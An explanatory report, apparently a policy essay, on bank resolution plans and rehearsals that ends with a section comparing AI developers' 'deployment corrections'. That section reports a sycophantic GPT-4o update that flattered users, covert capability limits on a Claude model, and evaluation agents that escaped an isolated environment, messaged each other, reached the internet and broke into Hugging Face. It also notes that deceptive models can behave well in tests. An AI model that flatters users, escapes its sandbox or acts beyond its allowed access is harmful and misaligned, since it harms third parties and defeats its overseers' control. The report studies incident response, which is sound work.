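These two findings are compatible because Swiss law required less than the crisis proved necessary. An emergency plan that satisfies the rules can keep Swiss payments and lending going. But the parent and the foreign businesses would be left to collapse, and the damage would spread through foreign financial markets and back to Switzerland. After the Credit Suisse crisis, FINMA and the government concluded that such a plan could not protect both domestic services and international stability. In its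 annual report, published in April, FINMA (2026) still described the plan as not ready to be implemented.

FINMA wants to make the emergency plan part of a wider set of options. One is a "solvent market exit", in which UBS would sell or close its businesses one after another while it could still pay its creditors. Another is a sale of the whole bank, ordered by the authorities. Each would give FINMA an alternative to the bail-in, which it lacked at Credit Suisse. But the law is unclear on whether FINMA could impose these options, so the regulator needs legislation before UBS can finish the planning. An ordered sale would also need a foreign buyer.

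In its latest assessment, published on November 25, 2026, FINMA again found the bail-in strategy feasible. Corriere del Ticino's *La capacità di UBS di affrontare una crisi finanziaria è migliorata* (2026) reports that UBS has become better at separating individual businesses and at quickly producing valuations and liquidity estimates. FINMA has also approved the recovery plan that UBS filed in 2025. Blick's *UBS a amélioré sa capacité de résolution en cas de crise* (2026) reports that the bank now makes more cautious assumptions about what it could raise by selling assets. Insufficient caution about this was one of the main faults in Credit Suisse's plan.

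Some obstacles are outside the bank's control. One was the doubt over US securities law in the Credit Suisse bail-in. PYMNTS's *SEC Clears Path for UBS Crisis Resolution Plans* (2026) reported that on July 8, 2026, a division of the SEC told UBS it would not recommend enforcement action over an exchange of bail-in bonds for shares. The letter is not a guarantee, but Credit Suisse had nothing like it. Another obstacle is cash. FINMA says that a successful bail-in of UBS would also need extensive liquidity support with a public guarantee, which UBS cannot supply by reorganizing.

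The most expensive change under discussion would require the parent bank to hold more capital. UBS now has to fund 45 percent of the value of its foreign subsidiaries with CET1 capital. If the parent has invested CHF 10 billion in a foreign subsidiary and can sell it for only CHF 4 billion in a crisis, it loses CHF 6 billion. The 45 percent rule provides CHF 4.5 billion to cover that loss, and the remaining CHF 1.5 billion comes out of capital that the parent needs for its other risks. If the requirement were 90 percent, the parent would have CHF 9 billion to cover the loss and could sell the subsidiary without endangering itself. Falling subsidiary values weakened Credit Suisse's parent bank in this way.

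On November 24, 2026, a parliamentary committee backed the 90 percent figure, which is close to the full coverage that the government and FINMA had recommended. UBS strongly opposes both proposals and says they would disadvantage it against foreign competitors. The larger chamber of parliament could make the final decision in December, according to trend.at's *UBS Fortschritte beim Abwicklungsplan 2025* (2026).

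A smaller Swiss case shows how long a known gap can stay open. PostFinance, the banking arm of the Swiss postal service, lacked enough loss-absorbing funds for its emergency plan, and FINMA's *Recovery and resolution* records that the bank promised to increase them by the end of 2025. In October 2026, finews.ch's *Notfallplan von Postfinance erfüllt nicht alle Anforderungen* reported that the plan still had gaps, while Raiffeisen's and Zürcher Kantonalbank's plans met the requirements.

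## What do rehearsals of these plans show?

Banks and authorities rehearse parts of a plan, often in what they call a dry run, to learn what the written plan cannot show, such as whether the person who has to approve a share issue will answer the phone on a Saturday.

### From a walkthrough to a surprise drill

Rehearsals differ mainly in who takes part and how much of the plan they carry out:

| Exercise | What happens | What it can reveal |
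|---|---|---|
| Walkthrough of a playbook | The staff responsible go through a procedure and show how they would do their part | Missing steps; tasks that belong to nobody |
| Tabletop exercise | Directors and senior managers face an invented crisis and make the decisions it calls for | Unclear authority; information that arrives too late |
| Live test of one capability | Staff do one job in full, such as producing a valuation, pledging collateral or filling a data room (the online store of documents that bidders inspect) | Missing data; steps that take longer than the plan assumes |
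| Joint exercise | Several authorities, often in different countries, work through the same crisis | Contacts that do not work; documents that another authority cannot use |

The SRB's *Operational Guidance on Resolvability Testing for Banks* (2025) arranges its tests in order of increasing difficulty. While a procedure is incomplete, the bank only discusses it. Once the procedure exists, staff demonstrate it, and when no material gaps remain, they simulate it in real time. The hardest test is a drill, in which staff carry out a few specific steps without advance warning.

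Some of the rules for simulations make it harder for a bank to overstate its readiness. Staff must write the necessary documents during the exercise, though they may start from templates. Consultants cannot replace the employees who would do the job in a crisis, and the bank must report any departure from its playbook. However, the bank may skip time spent waiting for others, so the simulation will not show how long a step takes if it depends on a court or a stock exchange.

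### The Credit Suisse valuation

The exercise closest to a real failure, among those with published findings, took place at Credit Suisse in November 2022, a month after the first run on the bank. FINMA wanted to test the figures in its restructuring plan, so Credit Suisse drew up a special balance sheet in real time for the group and its main companies. The authorities needed it to calculate whether a bail-in would restore the bank's capital and leave enough to absorb further losses.

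Besides the bank's own staff, 70 people from its crisis management group took part. Such a group brings together a global bank's home regulator and its most important foreign authorities. For Credit Suisse, the foreign authorities were normally the Bank of England, the Federal Reserve Board, the New York Fed and the FDIC. The SEC and New York State's financial regulator joined that same month.

FINMA judged the bank's data good and said the exercise was a key factor in getting foreign authorities to recognize a Swiss resolution. The authorities valued the bank again in March 2023. By then, according to the Financial Stability Board, FINMA had cut the time it needed to carry out a resolution from 7–10 days to 5.

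FINMA also called the result "clear evidence" that the preparations for valuation, funding and bail-in were all fit for purpose. The result is convincing evidence for the valuation, but FINMA says the exercise covered only the quantitative parts of the plan. An accurate balance sheet does not show that a bank can deliver new shares to its former bondholders, and the question of US securities law was still unresolved in March.

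An exercise can show how long a task takes, but not how much time there will be for it in a crisis. FINMA had assumed it would have two to four weeks' warning, but it got only a few days. On the evening of Thursday, March 16, it was still asking the bank to fill in the valuation figures in a plan that had to be ready by Sunday.

Between October 2022 and January 2023, the authorities and Credit Suisse also rehearsed an emergency central bank loan. They agreed on the data the bank would supply so that FINMA could quickly confirm to the central bank that Credit Suisse was solvent. This was useful preparation, but Credit Suisse's managers repeatedly decided not to borrow during those months.

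### Dry runs of recovery plans

In its 2018 report on recovery plans, the ECB suggested playbooks and dry runs as optional measures, according to Mondaq's *The ECB-SSM Discloses the Supervisory Practices Related to Recovery Planning*. EU law requires banks to test their preparations for resolution but still does not mention dry runs of recovery plans.

The EBA's *Report on Recovery Plans Dry Runs* (2026) is the best evidence on what banks do in practice. It covers the plans that 16 cross-border banking groups from ten EU countries filed in the second half of 2024. Two-thirds of the groups had carried out a dry run at some point. Preparation took from a few weeks to a few months, and the exercise itself lasted between an hour and a couple of days.

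Banks most often tested whether they could carry out particular recovery options, especially those that raise cash. They practiced pledging collateral, issuing debt and selling assets, sometimes on a test version of the real computer system. Many also simulated the breach of a recovery indicator and the decisions that would follow. Banks tested communication and the availability of information less often.

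None of the 16 tested every part of its plan in a single exercise. This matters because a plan can fail even if each part usually works. Suppose a plan has ten steps, each of which works 95 percent of the time, and a failure in one does not affect the others. The chance that all ten work is:

$$0.95^{10} \approx 0.60$$

In a real crisis, the same people also have to carry out several steps at once. A finance team that can produce a valuation in five days, or fill a data room in two, may not manage both in the same week. Testing each step separately will not reveal this problem.

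Most banks that held dry runs learned from them. They changed the steps for involving senior managers after a breach and added preparatory work to their recovery options. A few revised their own ratings of how feasible an option was, which is encouraging because ECB supervisors had disputed many such ratings.

Other banks reported good results and no lessons. According to the EBA, this tended to happen when the rehearsal's purpose was unclear or the bank was only responding to a supervisor's request. Even banks with mature plans learned from their dry runs, so a rehearsal that produced no lessons was more likely to have been too easy than to have tested an excellent plan.

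The EBA's evidence comes from banks' own plans, and its report does not name the banks. Most supervisors also rely on the banks' accounts, because they learn about a dry run only afterward, from the bank's next plan.

### The SRB's three-year program

The SRB has more control over resolution tests. It gives each bank a three-year testing program, which it updates every year. In one year, a bank might have to carry out one test that the SRB sets for all banks and two designed for that bank alone. Within a month of each test, the bank reports what went wrong and when it will fix it. The SRB also encourages banks to appoint an independent observer, who stays silent during the test and writes a separate report.

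One important test covers bail-in data, the up-to-date list of a bank's debts that an authority needs before it can write them down. The data must be no older than the day before the test. The SRB generally avoids holding the test at the end of a month or quarter, when banks prepare such figures anyway. This makes the test more realistic, because a run can start on any day.

In a crisis the bank has 24 hours to deliver the data, but in a test the SRB can allow three business days to accommodate labor law and staff availability. The SRB insists that the extra time must not make up for slow computer systems, but a test with the longer deadline still does not show whether enough people would come in over a weekend.

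Surprise is limited too. The SRB gives the bank's resolution team 24 hours' notice of a drill, but the bank already knows which quarter it will be in. SRB staff can also change the scenario during a test, but they tell the bank beforehand that this may happen. They use both methods only for procedures the bank has already tested.

This caution is reasonable because drills disrupt normal work and there is little point in surprising a bank with a procedure it has not finished writing. But the caution also means that surprise tests cover the procedures most likely to work, so a high pass rate would be weak evidence about the rest of the plan.

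When the SRB published its guidance in September 2025, the program did not yet include full testing of valuation, communication or the sale of a business, because the SRB was still revising its policies. The Credit Suisse exercise had tested valuation almost three years earlier.

### Forty-eight hours to fill a data room

The FDIC has concentrated on banks' ability to fill a data room quickly, which the agency considered a key lesson of the 2023 failures, according to Sullivan & Cromwell (2026). Few buyers will bid for a bank they could not examine, and those that do will probably offer less to allow for what they don't know.

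The FDIC expanded its expectations for capabilities testing in 2024. In April 2025 it ruled out any tests before 2026 and decided to focus the first round on data rooms, according to Debevoise's *FDIC Reduces IDI Resolution Plan Content Requirements* (2025). Testing was due to begin in early 2026 with banks that had filed full plans in 2025, and they would get about 30 days' notice. The FDIC exempted the bank subsidiaries of the eight US groups that regulators class as globally systemically important, because it tests those only through the parent companies' plans.

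In June 2026, the FDIC proposed to replace these compulsory tests with a voluntary one. A bank would have 48 hours to fill a data room with everything a bidder needs. If it succeeded, its deposit insurance premium would fall by 0.5 basis points (0.005 percent of the amount on which it pays), saving $5 million a year for a bank that pays on $100 billion. Participating banks would have to repeat the test every three years and, according to Sullivan & Cromwell, would get no partial credit.

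The proposed test has a clear standard, and the reward depends on what the bank can do rather than on what it writes. But the bank would have at least four weeks' notice, so it could collect many of the documents before the 48 hours began. Silicon Valley Bank, by contrast, failed two days after it announced its losses. The test is also voluntary, so a bank with poor records could decline to take it, and the FDIC would learn least about the banks that most need testing.

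The FDIC's proposal would also abolish the public sections of banks' plans, according to Cleary Gottlieb's *FDIC Proposes Overhaul of Resolution Planning Rule for Insured Depository Institutions* (2026). Banks would no longer have to tell the FDIC the results of their own exercises.

### Market reactions, fear and reluctance

Depositors and investors do not take part in a bank's rehearsals. A bank can practice preparing a subsidiary for sale, but it learns the price only when it asks for real bids, as Credit Suisse found. Similarly, no rehearsal could test whether clients would trust the bank on the Monday after a bail-in.

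Real fear is also hard to reproduce in a rehearsal. A manager who asks for a central bank loan in a simulation is following the playbook, but in a real crisis the same request may start a run or end the manager's career. Credit Suisse's yearly tests of central bank borrowing did not make its managers willing to borrow.

A simulation can still provide some evidence of directors' willingness to use a recovery option. If they refuse to use it even when nothing is at stake, supervisors should not count on it in a crisis. The SRB requires banks to report the options they discussed in a test and the reasons for their decisions, which should help expose such refusals. Directors' agreement is much weaker evidence, because they face no consequences for agreeing in a test.

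The same applies to authorities. The November exercise helped make a resolution of Credit Suisse possible, but the Swiss authorities preferred a merger.

Another limit of joint exercises is that they test only the people who take part. The Financial Stability Board concluded that home authorities should also contact regulators outside the crisis management group, particularly where markets open first. After the announcement that Credit Suisse's AT1 bonds would become worthless, authorities including those in Hong Kong and the European Union issued statements to reassure AT1 investors.

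### The case for repeated and less predictable tests

After the Credit Suisse crisis, FINMA called for regular exercises tailored to each institution and covering a range of scenarios, including digital bank runs. The Financial Stability Board wants authorities to keep practicing decisions at home and across borders. The EBA has published a handbook on simulations for resolution authorities and is preparing to coordinate EU-wide exercises.

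Repetition matters partly because staff and computer systems change, and partly because a single pass is weak evidence. Suppose a bank would miss its deadline one time in four. If each test is independent, its chance of passing three in a row is:

$$0.75^{3} \approx 0.42$$

At the FDIC's proposed rate of one test every three years, three tests would take at least six years, and a bank with a serious weakness would still have a good chance of passing all three.

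The argument for less predictable tests is that a bank can prepare for a known scenario without becoming better prepared for others. For this reason, some banks in the EBA's review avoid training staff before a test. Others found that exercises involving subsidiaries in several countries did not work without some notice.

Announced exercises are probably better for building a new procedure, since people learn more when they have time to discuss what went wrong. Short-notice tests are better for measuring whether the bank could use the procedure, and the time each step took shows this better than a pass does. Few of these times are public. Authorities have reason not to name a bank that did badly, because its depositors might withdraw their money, but they could publish typical completion times across all banks.

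## Have living wills made banks safer or easier to wind down?

A bank can do well in every rehearsal and still fail badly, so test results alone cannot show whether living wills have helped. Living wills might help by changing how banks are organized and what banks know about themselves, by convincing investors that the government will no longer rescue banks, or by changing what authorities do when a large bank fails. The evidence gets weaker in roughly that order.

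### Structure and information

American banks have put a lot of work into their plans. In the law review article *Too Scared to Use*, Zhang (2026) counts 914 plans from 163 institutions between July 2012 and December 2023. According to GAO figures that Zhang cites, a plan in the first three years cost its bank between $500,000 and $105 million a year and took up to about a million hours of work.

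As part of their living-will planning, banks set up separate service companies, rewrote supplier contracts and agreed to limits on cancelling derivatives. These changes address specific problems from the Lehman bankruptcy, and they are the best evidence for living wills.

The benefit of each new round of plans is less clear. Zhang argues that the first few plans may have pushed banks to simplify, but that by the tenth a bank is mostly editing an old document, so any improvement in how it is run will be tiny. This argument is based on incentives, not measurements. The Financial Stability Board's *2023 Resolution Report* (2023) gives some reason to think the work was unfinished. The authorities overseeing 29 of the largest global banks were broadly satisfied, but several still wanted improvements in funding, valuation and the ability to carry out a bail-in.

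### What happened to banks' funding costs

Investors who expect a government rescue will accept a lower return from a large bank, which amounts to a public subsidy. If living wills make a rescue less likely, the bank's funding costs should rise, so an increase would be a sign that the plans are working.

In a New York Fed study, *Resolving “Too Big to Fail”*, Cetorelli and Traina (2018) looked for such an increase in data on 159 listed US banks from 2009 to 2016. Of these banks, 23 had to write living wills. The largest filed first, in July 2012, and the others filed in July and December 2013.

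No exempt bank resembles JPMorgan Chase, so Cetorelli and Traina built a "synthetic control" for each of the 23 banks, a mix of exempt banks weighted so that its funding costs moved like the real bank's before the plans began. Any later gap between the two is the estimated effect of the plans. They calculated the cost of deposits and other debt from interest payments, and used share prices and analysts' profit forecasts to work out the return that shareholders required.

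They found that living wills raised the total cost of funding by 22 basis points (0.22 percentage points), or about a tenth. The effect was larger at banks that had posed more risk to the financial system in 2011. Multiplied by each bank's assets, the increase comes to about $42 billion a year. Citigroup, Bank of America, JPMorgan Chase and Goldman Sachs account for more than four-fifths of this, including $14.2 billion for Citigroup.

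Stress tests and stricter capital and liquidity rules arrived in the same years and fell mainly on the same banks, so their effects are hard to separate from those of living wills. Cetorelli and Traina use the staggered filing dates to help separate living wills from anything that affected all large banks at once. If their method works, it should show no change in the cost of deposits, which are already insured, and it shows none. They also argue that rules which make a bank safer should lower its funding costs, so the true effect of living wills may be larger than 22 basis points.

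These answers are only partly convincing. The filing dates depended on banks' size, but so did many of the other rules. The Federal Reserve issued its stress-testing rule for large banks in October 2012, three months after banks filed the first plans. Deposits would also have stayed cheap no matter which rule had raised the cost of equity.

Capital rules may have affected the result in another way too. If equity makes up a share $e$ of a bank's funding and costs $r_E$, while debt and deposits cost $r_D$, then:

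$$\text{total cost} = e \times r_E + (1 - e) \times r_D$$

Before living wills, equity supplied about 11 percent of the 23 banks' funding and cost about 10 percent a year. Their funding as a whole cost about 2 percent, so debt and deposits must have cost about 1 percent. Cetorelli and Traina estimate that living wills raised the cost of equity by about 80 basis points, which adds only 9 basis points to the total cost because equity was such a small share of funding. They also found that the banks cut their leverage by about 1.5 percent by the end of the period. That would raise equity's share by about 1.3 points, and replacing debt and deposits at 1 percent with equity at 10 percent adds roughly another 12 basis points.

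This rough calculation from averages suggests that around half of the increase may have come from banks using more equity. The new capital rules required them to do that, though living wills might also have encouraged it. The study is therefore reasonable evidence that the reforms as a whole reduced the subsidy, and weaker evidence that living wills did.

Even at GAO's highest figure, 23 banks would spend about $2.4 billion a year on their plans, far less than $42 billion. But a smaller subsidy mostly moves money from banks' investors to taxpayers. Society gains only to the extent that the smaller subsidy curbs moral hazard, where banks grow or take risks because someone else would bear the losses.

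The Financial Stability Board (2021) evaluated the reforms for banks that are "too big to fail" and concluded that they had reduced moral hazard and risks to the financial system, with net benefits for society. Few banks had gone through resolution by then, so the evaluation relied on indirect evidence, such as the remaining obstacles to resolution and the losses investors appeared to expect. It also assessed resolution policies together with closer supervision and requirements for more capital and bail-in debt, so it cannot show what living wills contributed. The Board had also helped design the reforms it was evaluating.

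Hellwig (2021), in *Twelve Years after the Financial Crisis*, criticized the consultation version for taking too narrow a view of equity. For example, a bank with plenty of equity does not have to shrink as much after a loss, which also protects others. If Hellwig is right, capital rules may deserve more of the credit for any improvement.

### What authorities did in 2023

Zhang uses the failures of 2023 to argue that authorities will not use resolution plans when they are needed. One reason given is that resolution deals with one firm at a time, so it may work when a single firm fails but not when panic spreads across the system. In Zhang's account, the panics of 1933, 2008 and 2023 ended only after the government supported the whole system, through deposit insurance or emergency lending.

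Zhang also argues that officials are too frightened to try an untested method during a panic, when they can't tell how far the trouble will spread. Silicon Valley Bank was unusual because more than 90 percent of its deposits were uninsured. But rising interest rates had reduced the value of every bank's bonds, and other banks of similar size were soon facing runs.

Zhang overstates slightly in writing that US regulators abandoned the playbook. Silicon Valley Bank's plan gave the FDIC several options, including a sale of the whole bank, and the FDIC sold much of it within about two weeks. Regulators departed from the playbook mainly by protecting uninsured depositors. Credit Suisse is a better example, because its problems were largely specific to the bank and the authorities still did not use their plan.

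Shareholders and large depositors may have drawn different lessons from these events. Shareholders in the failed US banks lost everything, so shareholders elsewhere still have reason to demand a higher return, but large depositors now have more reason to expect a rescue. Cetorelli and Traina's data end in 2016 and cannot show whether the change they found lasted.

### Objections to the plans

Jonathan Gould, who heads the OCC, used to write resolution plans for banks. In a January speech, Gould (2026) described them as the product of a huge compliance exercise, too long and unwieldy for anyone trying to deal with a failing bank. The Heritage Foundation's *Pull the Plug on 'Living Wills' for Banks* asks how managers could know in advance which assets they will sell, to whom and at what price. This criticism is fair for imagined failure scenarios and sale prices, but less convincing for lists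 of contracts, systems and legal entities, which an authority needs in any failure.

Another objection is that most of the plans' content is secret. The Heritage Foundation points out that creditors do not see the full plans or agree to them, as they would in a bankruptcy negotiated in advance. Regulators have good reason to keep serious weaknesses confidential, but investors who cannot read a plan have to rely on the regulators' assessment of it.

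That verdict can give false assurance. Zhang recounts that about a year before Credit Suisse collapsed, FINMA called the bank's emergency plan "effective and ready to implement". The plan covered only domestic services, and FINMA said at the time that some work on valuation and restructuring remained, but an outsider could easily have concluded that the whole bank could fail safely. Regulators can reduce this danger by stating exactly what they have approved and what nobody has tested.

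American living wills must also assume an ordinary bankruptcy. According to the Bipartisan Policy Center's *Bank Living Wills*, they cannot rely on the orderly liquidation authority, under which the FDIC can take over a failing financial company and lend to it from a special fund. Critics see little point in planning for bankruptcy, since officials would probably avoid it because it provides no public liquidity. Defenders reply that both routes need much the same data, contracts and legal structure.

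Regulators also expect the largest banks to estimate how much capital and cash they would need to get through bankruptcy, and to have it available. Gould has checked the models banks use for these estimates and thinks they depend too much on assumptions. Gould would prefer that regulators drop the requirements, or else give them a sound legal and analytical basis. Dropping them would strengthen the objection about liquidity.

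Finally, a plan that people trust could make officials more willing to tolerate risk. Suppose a bank has a 2 percent chance of failing and its failure would cause 100 units of damage, so the expected damage is 2 units. A plan that halves the damage from a failure reduces the expected damage to 1. If officials then relax other rules until the chance of failure is 4 percent, the expected damage returns to 2. If they also abandon the plan in the crisis, the expected damage is 4, twice what it would have been with no plan.

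Switzerland's former rebate on loss-absorbing debt came close to this. The recent loosening in the United States is different because Gould, one of its main advocates, has little faith in the plans.

### The American retreat

The OCC has gone furthest by withdrawing its recovery planning guidelines. About 18 months earlier, in October 2024, it had extended them to more banks and begun expecting banks to test their plans. Banks may still write recovery plans, and the OCC still expects them to plan for emergency funding. Opponents of the withdrawal argued that a bank without a recovery plan might panic under stress, and that recovery planning teaches each department its role.

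The OCC's figures for the burden are hard to reconcile. It estimated that the guidelines took banks about 672,000 hours a year, but the expected saving of $20 million is only about $30 per hour. Either the estimate of hours is too high or the estimate of savings is too low, unless banks intend to continue much of the work anyway.

Regulators cannot abolish the living wills that Congress requires from large banks' parent companies, but Gould has suggested that one every five to ten years would be enough. Gould abstained from the May 2026 vote on the feedback and, in a statement published by the OCC (2026), welcomed its mildness but called the process "extralegal" because regulators had repeatedly added requirements through letters and guidance without asking for public comment. In 2024, for example, they told the banks to set up a formal system for assuring regulators that their resolution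 capabilities work.

In the January speech, Gould said the agencies had based the 2016 rejections on expectations they had never published. That is a reasonable complaint about procedure, but regulators could fix the problem by consulting the public first, and it does not show that the requirements are useless. Gould also wrote that a large bank's failure will almost certainly not go according to plan. That is probably true, but it is also a reason to prepare for several outcomes, and Gould objected when regulators asked banks to do so.

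The FDIC's separate rule for insured banks would change more. Sullivan & Cromwell compare the current rule with the proposal of June 25, 2026:

| | Current rule | Proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Banks covered | At least $50 billion in assets, with shorter filings below $100 billion | At least $100 billion, rising with inflation |
| Frequency | Every two or three years, with updates in between | Every three years, without routine updates |
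| Approval by the bank's board | Required | Not required |
| FDIC's response | It can judge a plan not credible and demand a new one | It says which requirements the bank has not met, but cannot demand a new filing |
| Tests | Compulsory | Voluntary, in return for a lower insurance premium |

The proposal would remove more than half of the required content, according to Cleary Gottlieb. It would add a few practical items, such as a map of the bank's computer systems. The FDIC has also exempted all banks from filing under this rule in 2027.

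The FDIC had already waived some requirements in April 2025. RegReport's *Resolution planning requirements eased in 2025 will be proposed as permanent* (2025) explains that the agency's priority is to sell a failed bank over a weekend, or to run it briefly while looking for a buyer. The FDIC therefore wants facts about a bank rather than speculation about how the bank might fail. The emphasis on data makes sense after Silicon Valley Bank, but the FDIC may not find a buyer for a very large bank.

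Comments on the proposal closed on August 31. ABA Banking Journal's *ABA offers improvements for FDIC deposit insurance assessment, resolution plan proposals* (2026) reports that the American Bankers Association approved of the proposal's direction but thought it could go further. Gould voted for the proposal and also wants the FDIC to change its staffing to reduce its incentive to expand the exercise again, according to the OCC's *Comptroller Issues Statement at FDIC Board Meeting* (2026).

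### The case for keeping the plans

The FDIC is cutting back requirements it expanded after the 2023 bank failures, as Freshfields' *FDIC Proposes Sweeping Changes to Bank Resolution Planning Requirements* (2026) points out. When the agency proposed that expansion, the advocacy group Better Markets (2023) stressed two needs that still exist: insured depositors need their money quickly, and the FDIC has to limit losses to its insurance fund.

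Gould's evidence against insured banks' plans is also weaker than it looks. Gould cites Silicon Valley Bank and First Republic, which had filed plans and still cost the insurance fund billions, but regulators had not finished reviewing either bank's latest plan.

Gould also cites the law professor Michael Ohlrogge, who estimates that resolving failed banks over the past fifteen years has cost at least $45 billion more than it should have. Gould worries that planning contributed to the excess. However, Zhang counts 373 failures since 2010 among banks with less than $10 billion in assets, which were far too small to have to file plans, so planning could only have affected the costs of those failures indirectly.

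Gould's third piece of evidence supports better planning at least as much as it supports less planning. In December 2024 the FDIC's inspector general found that the agency was not ready enough to resolve large regional banks. But the inspector general also told the FDIC to improve these banks' plans, and blamed the plans' weaknesses partly on a pause in filing from 2018 to 2021 and a shortage of staff to review them.

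Zhang wants to expand the system even though regulators did not follow the plans in 2023. If Congress lowered the resolution regime's threshold from $250 billion to about $25 billion, the regime would cover at least 85 bank holding companies, and officials could practice on failures that do not threaten the whole economy. Zhang compares this with the Federal Reserve's emergency lending programs. The Fed took nine months to set up six during the financial crisis but two months to launch thirteen during the pandemic, partly because it could reuse the earlier designs.

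Although resolving a $25 billion bank would not prove that officials would dare to resolve one a hundred times larger, it would provide evidence from real failures, which rehearsals cannot. Zhang thinks Congress is unlikely to agree.

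## What can an AI developer do once a deployed model proves dangerous?

Most frontier AI developers run their best models on computers they control, and customers use the models over the internet. A developer can therefore restrict or withdraw a model after releasing it, but doing so takes preparation. *Adapting cybersecurity frameworks to manage frontier AI risks* (Ee, O'Brien and colleagues, 2023) examined the voluntary safety commitments that leading developers made in July 2023 and found gaps in how the developers would monitor released models and respond to incidents.

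In *Deployment corrections*, three of the same researchers had just proposed a way to fill those gaps (O'Brien, Ee and Williams, 2023). They used the title's term for the restrictions a developer can place on a model already in use, and introduced it in that paper. They expected some dangers to appear only after release. Earlier tests can miss a danger, especially if a deceptive model behaves well during them. Users can also make a released model more capable, for example by giving it new tools or building it into an agent, a system that carries out long tasks on its own.

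### Five kinds of correction

O'Brien and colleagues group the corrections into five kinds. Each depends on things the developer must already have in place:

| Correction | Example | What the developer needs beforehand |
|---|---|---|
| Limits on users | Blocking an account or a group of customers | Reliable information about who the users are; logs that link activity to accounts |
| Limits on access rates | Allowing fewer requests per hour | Usage data; a list of critical customers to exempt |
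| Limits on features | Filtering certain outputs | Filters it has already tested; a way to switch off one feature at a time |
| Limits on uses | Banning the model from high-stakes applications | Contracts that permit the ban; a way to detect violations |
| Shutdown | Taking the model off the market, or destroying it | Someone with the authority to decide; a fallback model; a record of every copy |

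In a rollback, the developer withdraws the new version of a model and brings back an older one as a fallback.

The paper also borrows a four-stage cycle from cybersecurity. During preparation, the developer decides what will trigger a correction and who can order one, and it warns customers that service may be interrupted. It then monitors how people use the model. If it finds a serious problem, it executes a correction and informs customers and the authorities. During follow-up, it repairs the model, restores service and works out what went wrong.

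In one of the paper's hypothetical cases, a company lets customers send more requests per hour, which makes agents built on its model far more useful. Journalists then reveal that a political group has used such agents to destabilize a small country's government. The company restores the old limit for everyone except approved customers such as emergency services. It needs several months to identify the culprits and add safeguards before it can raise the limit again.

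Restoring the old limit is easy, but the company can exempt emergency services from it only if it already knows which customers they are. The company also learns of the misuse from the press, so its own monitoring has failed. None of the five corrections works on a copy of the model's weights held by someone else.

### One model withdrawn twice

In April 2025, OpenAI had to withdraw an update to GPT-4o, a widely used model behind its chatbot ChatGPT. The update had made the model sycophantic. It flattered users, reinforced their doubts, fueled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the company began releasing the update on Thursday, April 24, and finished on Friday. By Sunday it could see that something was wrong. Late that night it removed much of the harm by changing the system prompt, the standing instructions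 that a model receives before each conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

The episode lasted about five days, and OpenAI needed three of them to recognize the problem. The quick fix gave OpenAI time to complete the slower one, much as a loan might keep a bank going while it sells a subsidiary. Recovery was also easier because OpenAI still had the old version and few people could have come to depend on an update only days old.

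OpenAI might have avoided the problem, because some expert testers had said before the release that the model felt slightly off. But the measured results were good, users in a small trial liked the update, and no test checked for sycophancy, so OpenAI went ahead. It has since said that it will let such concerns from testers block a release even when the measured results are good.

In August 2025, OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 for most ChatGPT users. This was a product decision, not a response to a danger. Thousands of users protested within hours. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, replied, "ok, we hear you all on 4o" (Fortune, 2026). Within days, paying customers could use GPT-4o again.

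*Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026) analyzed 1,482 English-language posts from the protest on X. About 13 percent described dependence on the model for work, and about 27 percent described an emotional attachment to it. One user, who relied on GPT-4o as a partner in a creative business, complained of losing it without notice. Posts that described OpenAI as taking away users' choice were more likely to demand rights for users, though Lai cautions that this does not establish a cause.

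The posts came from only 381 accounts, so they are weak evidence about the average customer, but they show that a small, committed group can make it hard to withdraw a model. OpenAI (2026) attributed the reversal to a subset of paying users, some of whom needed more time to move their work to another model. OpenAI gave two weeks' notice when it retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT in February 2026, when only 0.1 percent of users were still choosing the model each day.

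A developer withdrawing a dangerous model would have a stronger reason to stand firm, but it could not give users six months to adjust. It might also get little sympathy, because users may not see a correction as protection, especially if they like the behavior that worries the developer. In April, the problem with GPT-4o was that it was too eager to please, and in August, its warmth was part of what people missed.

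### When a narrow limit becomes a shutdown

O'Brien and colleagues hoped that targeted limits would spare most customers. Two episodes in June 2026 show how hard this can be.

On June 9, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 with hidden limits on its use for AI research. Anthropic dropped the policy after researchers and developers accused it of "secret sabotage", according to *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026). A secret restriction may be harder for a malicious user to get around, but it leaves honest customers with worse results and no explanation. If the model causes a researcher's experiment to fail, the researcher may wrongly blame the method.

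Three days after the release, the US government ordered Anthropic to block foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and a related model, Mythos 5. CADE Project's *Anthropic disables Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after US order* explains that the order covered foreigners inside the United States as well as abroad. Anthropic suspended both models for everyone to make sure it complied, presumably because it could not establish every user's nationality at short notice. Limiting who can use a model is in many cases the mildest correction, but here it led to a shutdown for all customers.

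Restoring the models required negotiation. Axios' *How the world's top AI models were revived* (2026) reports that Anthropic co-founder Tom Brown and government specialists went through the models' behavior under stress line by line. By early July, it was still unclear when customers in allied countries would regain access. A developer may have no agreed standard for when a suspended model can return, whereas a bank in resolution reopens on Monday if all goes well.

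### The intrusion into Hugging Face

The most serious test so far involved models under evaluation at OpenAI. In July 2026, the company was measuring how well its models could find and exploit weaknesses in software. It had switched off some safeguards to see their full abilities, and it ran the agents in what it believed was an isolated environment. The agents got out and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data. The dates come from a technical report by OpenAI:

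| Date in 2026 | What happened | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | A team saw agents exchanging messages and reaching the internet without permission | The leaders who handled the July response did not grasp the significance of the messages |
| June 27 | A security tool raised an alert | On-call staff traced it to the evaluation and advised that the run could continue |
| July 4–7 | The agents' activity brought down an internal service | It took the service offline, rebuilt it and resumed the tests |
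| July 8–13 | Agents regained internet access and broke into Hugging Face | It did not detect the intrusion |
| July 16–17 | Hugging Face announced that it had been attacked | It asked Hugging Face, as a customer, whether its own data was affected |
| July 19 | Another security alert | It began stopping the tests |
| July 20–21 | Stolen credentials linked the two investigations | It told Hugging Face on July 20 and the public on July 21 |
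| July 23–29 | Responders looked for other versions of the main model | It locked the weights by July 23, stopped all training and use of the model on July 25, and shut down one more version on July 29 |

Hugging Face, the victim, was the first to notice the attack. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) says that its own monitoring caught the attack, and that it removed the intruder, replaced the stolen credentials and informed law enforcement. The company did not yet know whose model was responsible.

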